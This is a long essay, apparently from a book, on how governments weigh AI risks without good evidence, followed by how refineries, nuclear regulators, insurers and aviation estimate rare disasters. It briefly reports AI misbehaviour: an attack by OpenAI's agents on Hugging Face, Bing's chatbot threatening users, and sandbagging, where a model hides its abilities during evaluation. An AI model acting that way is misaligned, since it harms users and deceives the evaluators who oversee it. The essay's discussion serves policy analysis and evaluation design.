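Uncertainty also doesn't favour one policy over another. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their views on legitimacy give a partial answer. They hold that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the restriction. Placing the burden there doesn't show that the danger is small.

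### Marginal risk

Another way to discipline claims about AI is to ask only about its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing technology:

marginal risk = expected harm with AI − expected harm without it

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to depart from existing regulation only once they understand how much risk AI adds compared with existing computer systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports and criticises his view. Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to biological weapons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but they consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk because information about these weapons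 is already online. They would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which would hinder attackers whether or not they used AI.

The question is a good one, but showing that information is online doesn't answer it, because a novice may be unable to follow a paper that an AI system could explain. The trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, but it couldn't rule out that the models doubled the chance of success on a typical task.

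The answer also depends on the baseline for comparison. Suppose a novice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon without AI, and each of ten successive models makes success 25 per cent more likely than the last. A developer who compares each model with its predecessor will find a small increase every time, but the tenth model makes success about nine times as likely as it was without AI (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing new models with the tools of 2021.

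Asking about marginal risk doesn't always favour observed harms. Phishing has many victims, but most of its methods are older than language models, and in Heiding's experiment AI-written emails fooled people no more often than human experts' emails did. Applied consistently, the test would attribute to AI only the part of today's fraud that AI added. That could be much less than the total, though it would include fraud that happened because AI made attacks cheaper and more numerous.

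### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the argument reached the California legislature. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to be able to shut down the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

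Several members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, opposed the bill in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Casper and colleagues cite the letter and the veto as an example of rejecting a bill because nobody had yet observed the harms it addressed.

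This is fair to the letter but only partly fair to Newsom. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". One of his main objections was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even when they did something trivial. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", which would examine where AI capabilities were heading as well as what had already gone wrong. But he also praised other bills for dealing with "specific, known risks", so both camps could find support in the message.

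Senator Scott Wiener rejected the suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis. In a statement from his office, he said the veto meant that companies building an extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Newsom had also asked three scholars to lead a study of the question. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that policymakers should consider evidence from predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as from observed harms. They argue that medicine can insist on randomised trials because its methods are mature, but that the science of testing AI is too young for such a standard. They took no position on any particular bill.

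On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The law doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models. It kept a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, although Newsom had criticised that approach the year before. California therefore legislated on hypothetical harms, mainly by requiring information about them.

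### What a demand for evidence can miss

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell think such demands for information should come first. They don't object to evidence itself, but they argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, and that a government that waits for evidence will keep neglecting the dangers it underrepresents.

People often confuse two biases, one against effects that are hard to measure and the other against effects that have no precedent. The table compares them, with examples.

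| | Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Already happening | Openly hostile statements about a group | Subtle bias in how a model describes different groups |
| Not yet seen | Whether a model can answer the questions a weapon-maker would ask | Whether people could lose control of an advanced system |

A rule that puts observed harms first is supposed to neglect only hypothetical ones. In practice it would probably also neglect harms that are already happening but that few people have recorded. Developers can train a model to stop insulting people, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which models still showed subtler biases after such training.

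This should also worry people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to growing inequality, the erosion of trust and the decline of the free press. These dangers are present or familiar, but they are much harder to measure than stolen money, so a government that acted only on good data would miss them too.

A hypothetical danger can also become an observed one. The same essay predicted that agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world settings. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was far from catastrophic, but it is evidence against this prediction.

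Casper and colleagues illustrate unprecedented dangers by comparing AI to dams and power plants that run well for years and then fail suddenly. Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Challenger doesn't quite fit, because there had been warning signs. Seals on the shuttle's boosters had been damaged on earlier flights, and engineers had argued against launching in the cold. The case better supports the claim that success can lead people to ignore warnings than the claim that disasters come without warning.

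### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what a developer may do with an AI system, and process regulation, which governs how the developer goes about its work. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a labelling rule sooner, since the rule would reduce the uncertainty.

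They propose 15 such measures. Developers would document their security, register their most advanced models with the government, report serious incidents and let independent assessors examine the risks. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its release in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a dangerous design could later help someone sue the company. A company that follows this advice has a reason to leave dangers undocumented, and its silence may then look like a lack of evidence.

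They argue that the main drawback is that some companies would fill in unnecessary forms, which they consider negligible beside the possible harms. This probably underestimates the difficulty, because someone still has to decide which risks an assessment must cover. A regulator who lists only measurable risks would spread the streetlight effect to every company at once. A size threshold would also miss a small but dangerous model, as Newsom feared, though the mistake is less serious when being above the threshold only means paperwork.

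The scholars whom Casper and colleagues criticise have since moved closer to them. In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, proposed that "highly committal" policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found the proposal vague and complained that five of the researchers had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A revised version in July 2025 disclosed several such ties and called for testing before release and monitoring after it, more public disclosure, and legal protection for outside researchers, most of which are among Casper and colleagues' 15 measures.

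### Do the tobacco and climate parallels hold?

People have used calls for more evidence to delay action on serious harms before. Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three quotations is about AI and which come from old disputes over smoking and global warming. All three warn against acting before the science is settled, and they are hard to tell apart. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company play down the dangers of smoking, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

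But the tobacco companies were denying harm that had already appeared in death records. The quotation about smoking comes from a doctor's testimony to Congress in 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Nobody has similar records for AI-enabled epidemics. Whether or not a danger is real, a company with something to lose will ask for more evidence, so we learn very little about the danger from its request. The tobacco case is a better argument for requiring companies to disclose what they know.

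Global warming is a somewhat closer parallel. In 1990, when the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic action, scientists were still debating whether they could detect human influence on the climate. But they had already measured rising carbon dioxide for more than 30 years and understood why it traps heat.

The response to ozone depletion is a strong precedent for acting before damage appears. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that gases used in spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most of these sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe this as predicting damage before anyone had detected it.

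Even so, the chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory and measure the gases in the air. Forecasts of AI-enabled biological attacks have a few pieces of comparable evidence, such as tests of what models know, but they also depend on many unknowns, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Forecasts of AI causing human extinction depend on even more unknowns. The ozone case shows that acting on a prediction can be sensible, and suggests how good the prediction should be before a government bans something.

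### When fear exceeds the evidence

People can also give too much weight to dangers they can't measure. One cause is what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect, in which people with strong feelings about an outcome focus on how bad it is and barely consider how likely it is. He cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid different risks. The table shows the median answers.

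| Risk | Paid to avoid a 1% chance | Paid to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid losing the money when the risk was 99 times as high, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. Officials can also neglect how unlikely a threat is. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney said in 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty.

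Extinction is at least as frightening as an electric shock, so estimates of its probability may barely affect how people respond. People may also interpret these estimates very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent.

Kasirzadeh worries that extreme scenarios crowd out work on the failures of today's systems. Her own evidence suggests this had not happened in academic research. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023, and only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. About two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risks. But her complaint is mainly about public debate and lawmaking, and a count of papers can't show what politicians focused on.

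Work on today's failures may be underfunded for other reasons. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a US government study that found far more resources going to testing AI before release than to monitoring how it performs in use. Limited monitoring makes it harder for everyone to discover both common harms and the early signs of rare ones.

### The Iraqi weapons that inspectors did not find

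The intelligence failure before the Iraq war shows that fear of missing a hidden danger can lead people into serious error. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, but investigators found no stockpiles. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

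The analysts had reasons to be suspicious. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and the analysts had underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. They also knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors. When they later found little evidence of weapons, many of them took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well.

Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, said in 2002 that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which is true only if the search was unlikely to find anything. Between November 2002 and March 2003, United Nations inspectors made hundreds of visits in Iraq and found no active weapons programmes. Each failed search that had a fair chance of success should have made the weapons seem less likely. But anyone who believed that Iraq could hide its weapons from every inspector had no reason to change their mind, whatever the inspectors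 reported.

AI evaluators could make the same mistake with sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. Suspecting this is reasonable, but an evaluator who takes a dangerous result as proof of danger and a safe result as proof of deception learns nothing from the test. She can avoid this by writing down beforehand which results would reassure her.

In 2002 someone could have reasoned that Iraq had no banned weapons because nobody had proved that it did. This would have been a clear case of the McNamara fallacy, but the conclusion would have been largely right. Showing that someone has committed the fallacy removes one bad reason for thinking a risk is small, without giving any reason to think it is large.

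A critic who claims that a neglected AI risk is large has to argue for its size separately from its neglect. Evidence of neglect may justify looking into a danger, but most unmeasured dangers are probably minor. If neglect alone established importance, every untested scenario would have an equal claim on the budget.

### Where the two sides agree

The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts published in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. As Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes, the experts make no specific policy recommendations, which leaves the choice to governments.

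People who disagree about the danger can still agree on some actions. Suppose a restriction costing $2 billion a year would prevent the damage from a danger that may not be real. If the danger is real, it has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion a year. The last column of the table shows the most it would be worth paying, for one year's decision, for a test that settled whether the danger is real.

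| Chance that the danger is real | Expected damage in a year | Restrict without a test? | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3 billion | Yes | $1.4 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | No | $0.8 billion |
| 0.01% | $1 million | No | $0.8 million |

Someone who believes the first row would restrict now, while someone who believes the second would not. Both should still be willing to pay hundreds of millions for the test, because it could spare the first person an unnecessary restriction or alert the second to a necessary one. Someone who believes the third row would pay much less, so people who can imagine thousands of unlikely scenarios can't expect a costly study of each.

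The example assumes that a test can give a clear answer before the harm occurs. For some dangers, such as a lasting loss of control over AI, the catastrophe might be the first conclusive evidence. In that case, the two people would be back to arguing about the restriction itself.

In practice, the agreement covers much of what Casper and colleagues want. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor support what they also call "evidence-seeking policies", and they would judge every AI policy partly by how much it helps people gather evidence. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) lists transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground. They also favour measures that would help whether or not AI makes attacks more likely, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that governments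 have done little of this.

Another approach is to agree in advance on how to respond to a given test result. Someone who doubts that any model will soon be able to guide a novice through making a virus gives up little by agreeing to strict controls on any model that can. Someone who expects such a model next year gets a commitment that will apply once a test shows that ability. They would still have to agree on the test, which is difficult when quizzes and laboratory trials give such different results.

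### Facts and values

Some of the remaining disagreement is factual, and evidence could eventually settle it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely even if its goals differ from theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting access to powerful models would help for only a few months, until similar ones became widely available.

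Evaluations can't settle how much freedom a person should give up to protect others from a danger she doesn't believe in. Narayanan and Kapoor want a stronger justification for a restriction when the harm has not yet occurred, and when the restriction burdens companies rather than the criminals who would misuse their products. Someone more concerned with avoiding irreversible losses might put the burden of proof on the developer instead, because an epidemic, unlike a mistaken restriction, can't be reversed.

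People also disagree about how to weigh helping a teenager who is being blackmailed today against slightly reducing the chance that millions will die. Multiplying probabilities by deaths gives an answer only for those who accept that lives should be added up this way. Some include the loss of all future generations in the harm of extinction, which can make even a tiny risk of it outweigh every present harm. Others see that result as a good reason to distrust the calculation.

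## How did hazardous industries stop relying on accident counts?

People who disagree about how to weigh a rare catastrophe against everyday harms may still want a good estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Oil refiners, nuclear engineers and insurers all needed such an estimate, because a single explosion, meltdown or hurricane could cause greater losses than decades of ordinary incidents. Their records of past harm looked reassuring but gave them little evidence about the next disaster. Each industry found better evidence, though none eliminated the uncertainty.

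### The injury rate at Texas City

In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told a visiting executive that they had achieved their "best ever" injury rate. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured another 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB, concluded in its 2007 report that the low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of the danger.

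The rate is the number of recordable injuries for every 100 full-time workers in a year:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is how many hours 100 people work in a year. The official American rate leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted each death as one injury, so 15 deaths would have raised the rate no more than 15 sprained ankles.

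Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and similar mishaps, which a company can reduce with handrails, gloves and careful driving. Explosions usually have other causes, such as a corroded pipe or a faulty gauge. Suppose a refinery has 2,000 full-time workers and 20 injuries a year, a rate of 1.0 per 100 workers. Its managers lay non-slip flooring, which prevents five injuries a year. They also save money by postponing repairs, which raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The injury rate drops to 0.75 and will probably stay there for decades, even though an explosion is now 20 times as likely.

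Workers restarting a 170-foot tower at Texas City pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The people who died were in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the stack.

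BP had better evidence than the injury rate. After the explosion, it set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel. The panel found that releases of hazardous material from the refinery's equipment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Chance alone would normally change a count of about 400 by only 20 or so from year to year. More thorough reporting might explain part of the increase, but managers had good reason to investigate it.

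BP also had explicit warnings. A refinery business plan dated 15 March 2005 said that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". According to the CSB, BP's senior executives had considered intervening further but did not, because injury rates had improved. They had treated injury rates, which are a proxy for hazards such as falls, as a measure of explosion risk.

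BP's bonus scheme encouraged reliance on the injury rate, which was its only safety measure in 2003 and 2004. The refinery also tracked the share of fixes required by its process safety programme that it had completed, but BP removed that measure from the bonus formula in 2003. The completion rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the manager responsible linked the fall to the change in bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict such a fall when an employer rewards only some of the work.

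The government's workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by focusing its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for plants where accidents were rare but could be catastrophic.

### Counting leaks and near misses

According to Keim's 2012 slides, *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*, in March 2007 the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard for measuring the risk of major accidents. Keim reports that the committee's three union members withdrew in August 2009, and API published the standard in April 2010.

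API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, sorts indicators into four tiers and excludes slips, trips and falls. The examples in the table apply the tiers to Texas City.

| Tier | What it counts | Example | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with greater consequences | The 2005 explosion | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak from a pipe | Public reporting |
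| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Liquid rising above a tower's safe level | Inside the plant |
| 4 | How well people maintain and run the plant | The share of required safety fixes completed | Inside the plant |

Tier 1 is the most lagging because it counts harmful or dangerous releases after they happen, while Tier 4 is the most leading because it includes problems such as missed inspections, which can come long before a leak. The lower tiers also produce far more data. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups in the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of its gauge, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report these episodes. Under the new system, a refinery that treated them as Tier 3 events would have had repeated warnings about the same tower.

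Near misses also help only if someone investigates them. The same vent system had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. BP's databases had no record of three of them, and the company had investigated only two as safety incidents.

The new indicators can mislead too. At the end of 2005, BP's Whiting refinery in Indiana could report either 250 overdue piping inspections or 51,870, depending on whether it counted whole piping systems or each point where inspectors measured pipe thickness. Other BP refineries used only one of the two methods, which made their figures hard to compare. The Cherry Point refinery reported almost no overdue inspections, but the Baker Panel's consultants found several vessels and many pipes that were overdue. Even a plant with no overdue inspections can have an accident, because equipment may fail between inspections.

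Goodhart's law still applies. Texas City staff habitually ticked off safety tasks they had not done. If managers earn a bonus for completing safety fixes, some will mark the fixes as complete without repairing anything. API standardised Tiers 1 and 2 so people could compare companies, but left each company to define its own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4. That lets a plant choose measures suited to its hazards, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it has chosen easy ones.

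The industry changed its view of safety gradually. Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* reports that a refiners' association gave Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, its Gold Award for safety in 2006 and 2007. In April 2010, the month API published its standard, an explosion there killed seven workers. The Texas Tribune found that at least 64 energy company workers and contractors had died in the decade before the Texas City explosion and at least 58 in the decade after it. These totals do not suggest a dramatic improvement, but they are a weak test of the standard because it was in force for only half of the second decade and the totals combine deaths from explosions with deaths from other causes.

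### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers could not wait for enough meltdowns to calculate a rate. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 200 reactor-years without a meltdown (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The calculation that gave an upper bound for AI-enabled attacks gives one here of about 3 / 200, or one meltdown every 67 reactor-years. The clean record was therefore consistent with up to one and a half meltdowns a year in a country with 100 reactors.

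Nuclear engineers instead estimated the chance of a meltdown from the failures that could lead to it. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, uses two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards to its possible causes. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a leaking pipe, and works forwards to its possible consequences.

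Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and either one can cool it. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But both use the same power supply, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The fault tree adds the two ways of losing cooling:

chance of losing both pumps ≈ 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011

The shared power supply accounts for most of the danger, so buying a third pump would achieve little unless it had its own supply.

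Suppose a pipe leaks once every 100 years and, if both pumps fail, the operators have a 90 per cent chance of starting a backup in time. The event tree has three branches.

| What happens after a leak | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pump works | 0.9989 | Core safe |
| Both pumps fail and the backup works | 0.0011 × 0.9 = 0.00099 | Core safe |
| Both pumps and the backup fail | 0.0011 × 0.1 = 0.00011 | Core damaged |

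Multiplying the last figure by the yearly chance of a leak gives 0.01 × 0.00011, or about one damaged core every 900,000 years from this sequence. A full assessment adds up many such sequences. If the analyst had forgotten the shared power supply, her estimate would have been one every 10 million years, wrong by a factor of 11, even though all her figures for the pumps were right.

### The Reactor Safety Study

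The Reactor Safety Study, published in October 1975, was the first large application of these methods to commercial reactors. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, analysed two American plants for the government. The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about once in 3,300. Many engineers had thought meltdowns were much rarer.

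The study was more useful for identifying the main sources of risk. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that smaller leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk, because they were much more common and could still lead to a meltdown if several safeguards failed.

The study's executive summary presented the results with more confidence than they deserved. It compared the risk that a nuclear accident would kill 1,000 people, assuming the country had 100 reactors, with the risk that a meteorite would. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the methods were sound but that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its estimates. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

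One difficulty was how to treat failures with a shared cause. If two pumps each fail 1 per cent of the time, both fail together 1 time in 10,000 if they are independent, but 1 time in 100 if whatever breaks one always breaks the other. When the team lacked data to choose between such extremes, it sometimes took their geometric mean, which here would be 1 in 1,000. Nothing about the pumps makes that figure correct, so using it is close to assigning an arbitrary number, as in Yankelovich's second step.

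In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. On 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, so coolant kept escaping. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the plant released little radiation.

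American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At a rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown was about 2 per cent, or about 11 per cent at the study's upper bound for the rate. A single accident therefore did not prove the estimate wrong, but it cast doubt on the more confident readings of it.

The accident supported the study's method more than its headline figure, because it involved a small leak and a human error, the kind of combination the study had identified as important. But the team had not analysed a reactor of the same design, and its fault trees could not prevent an accident at a plant whose operators had not learned from them.

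### Scoring near misses

The operators at Three Mile Island could also have learned from another plant. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that cutting back the water could be disastrous under other conditions, but the company did not send plants clear new instructions before the Three Mile Island accident.

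Lewis's group had recommended in 1978 that the NRC use the study's methods to analyse such precursors. The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following year. For each event, analysts take the failures that happened as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

Consider the invented reactor again. If a pipe really leaks and one pump really fails, only the other pump, the power supply and the backup remain:

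chance of core damage ≈ (0.01 + 0.001) × 0.1 = 0.0011

The event carried about a 1 in 900 chance of core damage, even though nobody was hurt and the operators had everything under control within minutes. An accident count would not include it, but the NRC counts any event with at least a 1 in a million chance of core damage as a precursor, and any with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance as a significant precursor.

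Adding up the scores and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives a rough estimate of how often to expect core damage. In 1982 the programme's first major report identified 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979. It put the rate of severe core damage in those years at between 1 in 600 and 1 in 200 per reactor-year, at least 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's central estimate. The nuclear industry thought this far too high. The disagreement was partly about how likely operators were to recover from failures, which is hard to infer from cases where they succeeded.

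The programme can reveal dangers that build up without causing an accident. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC estimated that the plant's problems had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the preceding year.

But a precursor's score comes from a model, so it leaves out any route to disaster that nobody has put in the model. At Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment at once, and three cores melted. Having many backup generators gave little protection because the same wave could disable nearly all of them. The plant's defences were designed for a much smaller tsunami, although analysts can model floods and some had warned of larger tsunamis.

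### Simulated hurricanes

Before the 1990s, many American insurers set their hurricane premiums using an average of storm losses over the previous 20 or 30 years. Few severe hurricanes had struck Florida since the mid-1960s, and people had since built many more houses along its coast. The average was therefore based on years with few severe storms and less property to destroy. In 1986 an industry research group studied how insurers would cope with two $7 billion hurricanes, which seemed an extreme scenario.

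Hurricane Andrew hit the area south of Miami on 24 August 1992 and cost insurers about $15.5 billion. Eleven insurers failed, by the most commonly cited count. Allstate, one of the largest, reportedly paid more in claims than it had earned in all its years in Florida.

Karen Clark, who had founded the modelling firm AIR in 1987, had been telling insurers that losses on this scale were possible. Within hours of the storm's arrival she faxed her clients an estimate of more than $13 billion. Many of them found it unbelievable, but it proved too low. Insurers soon adopted catastrophe models like hers, which work in four steps:

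1. Simulate thousands of years of storms, using records and the physics of hurricanes to vary their paths and wind speeds.
2. List the insured buildings, with their locations, values and types of construction.
3. Use damage curves, drawn from engineering and past claims, to estimate how much of each building's value a given wind would destroy.
4. Apply the terms of the insurance policies to work out what the insurer would owe.

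Imagine an insurer that covers 1,000 houses worth $200,000 each. Its model simulates 10,000 years, with at most one damaging storm in each.

| Kind of year | Number of simulated years | Share of value destroyed | Loss in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damaging storm | 9,750 | None | None |
| Moderate hurricane | 200 | 5% | $10 million |
| Severe hurricane | 50 | 50% | $100 million |

The average loss is (200 × $10 million + 50 × $100 million) / 10,000, or $700,000 a year. An insurer with only 20 years of records would have about a 60 per cent chance of having seen no damaging storm, and might conclude that the risk was close to zero. Charging the right average premium is not enough, because a severe hurricane would cost as much as 143 years of average losses. The insurer also needs large reserves or must pay another company to share the risk. If developers build another 1,000 similar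 houses and the insurer covers them, it can double the losses in the model at once, while an average of past claims would take decades to reflect the change.

Insurers seem to have become more resilient. Four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004 and together cost insurers more than Hurricane Andrew had, but far fewer insurers failed. The models don't fully explain this, because Florida had also set up a state fund to help cover losses, and insurers had raised deductibles and bought more protection.

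The models have since both underestimated and overestimated losses by wide margins. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, most early model estimates were well below the roughly $40 billion that private insurers eventually paid. Levees in New Orleans failed, and a shortage of builders and materials raised repair costs, neither of which could have been predicted from the wind alone. In 2006 the modelling firm RMS raised its estimates of hurricane losses along the Gulf and Florida coasts for the next five years by about 40 per cent, but few severe storms came and losses were well below the forecast.

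Floods in Thailand in 2011 cost insurers more than $10 billion, and few of them had a model of flooding there. Many foreign manufacturers had built factories on the same flood plain, so insurers who thought they had spread their risks among different companies had overlooked a shared cause, as with the reactor's two pumps. They could have seen much of the danger by listing where the insured factories stood, even without a good estimate of how often the river would flood.

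### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Airlines have so few fatal crashes that they also need evidence from near misses, but often only the crew knows about them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

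Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots might not trust the aviation regulator, which can punish them. The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes, whereas Texas City workers feared blame if they did.

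Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often something happens. Collecting records of many near misses also doesn't ensure that anyone will act on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in existing records covering just over three years.

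### What these methods need

An industry can learn about large accidents from small events only if the two share causes. Overfilling a tower without an explosion is rarer than a worker's fall, but it is far more informative about explosions because overfilling can lead to one. Anyone choosing precursors of AI harms would likewise have to show that the precursors share causes with those harms.

Fault trees can work when accidents are rare, if engineers understand how a system fails and have data on its parts. Many plants use similar pumps and valves, and engineers can test them thousands of times without risking a meltdown. They have less evidence when people are part of the system, because an operator in an emergency may do something the fault tree doesn't include. Catastrophe models depend on the physics of storms and on insurance claims from ordinary ones. They are less reliable for storms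 stronger than any on record, or for places without good building records.

The risk of deliberate attacks is even harder to estimate. After the attacks of September 2001, the firms that modelled hurricanes built models of terrorism for insurers. Engineers could calculate fairly well what a truck bomb would do to an office tower, because they had tested explosives and studied earlier bombings. But to estimate how often terrorists would attack and which buildings they would target, the firms had to rely largely on the opinions of former intelligence officers and other experts. Unlike a hurricane, a terrorist can respond to precautions, for example by choosing another building after seeing guards outside the first.

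## How do governments, banks and climate scientists plan for risks they cannot count?

The firms that modelled terrorism for insurers had to rely on experts' opinions about how often attacks would occur. Climate scientists, emergency planners and bank supervisors have faced similar gaps in their knowledge of ice sheets, new diseases and financial crises. At first, their official figures either left these risks out or estimated them from recent data. All three groups later began, in different ways, to report risks that have no reliable probability alongside those that do.

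### The ice missing from the 2007 range

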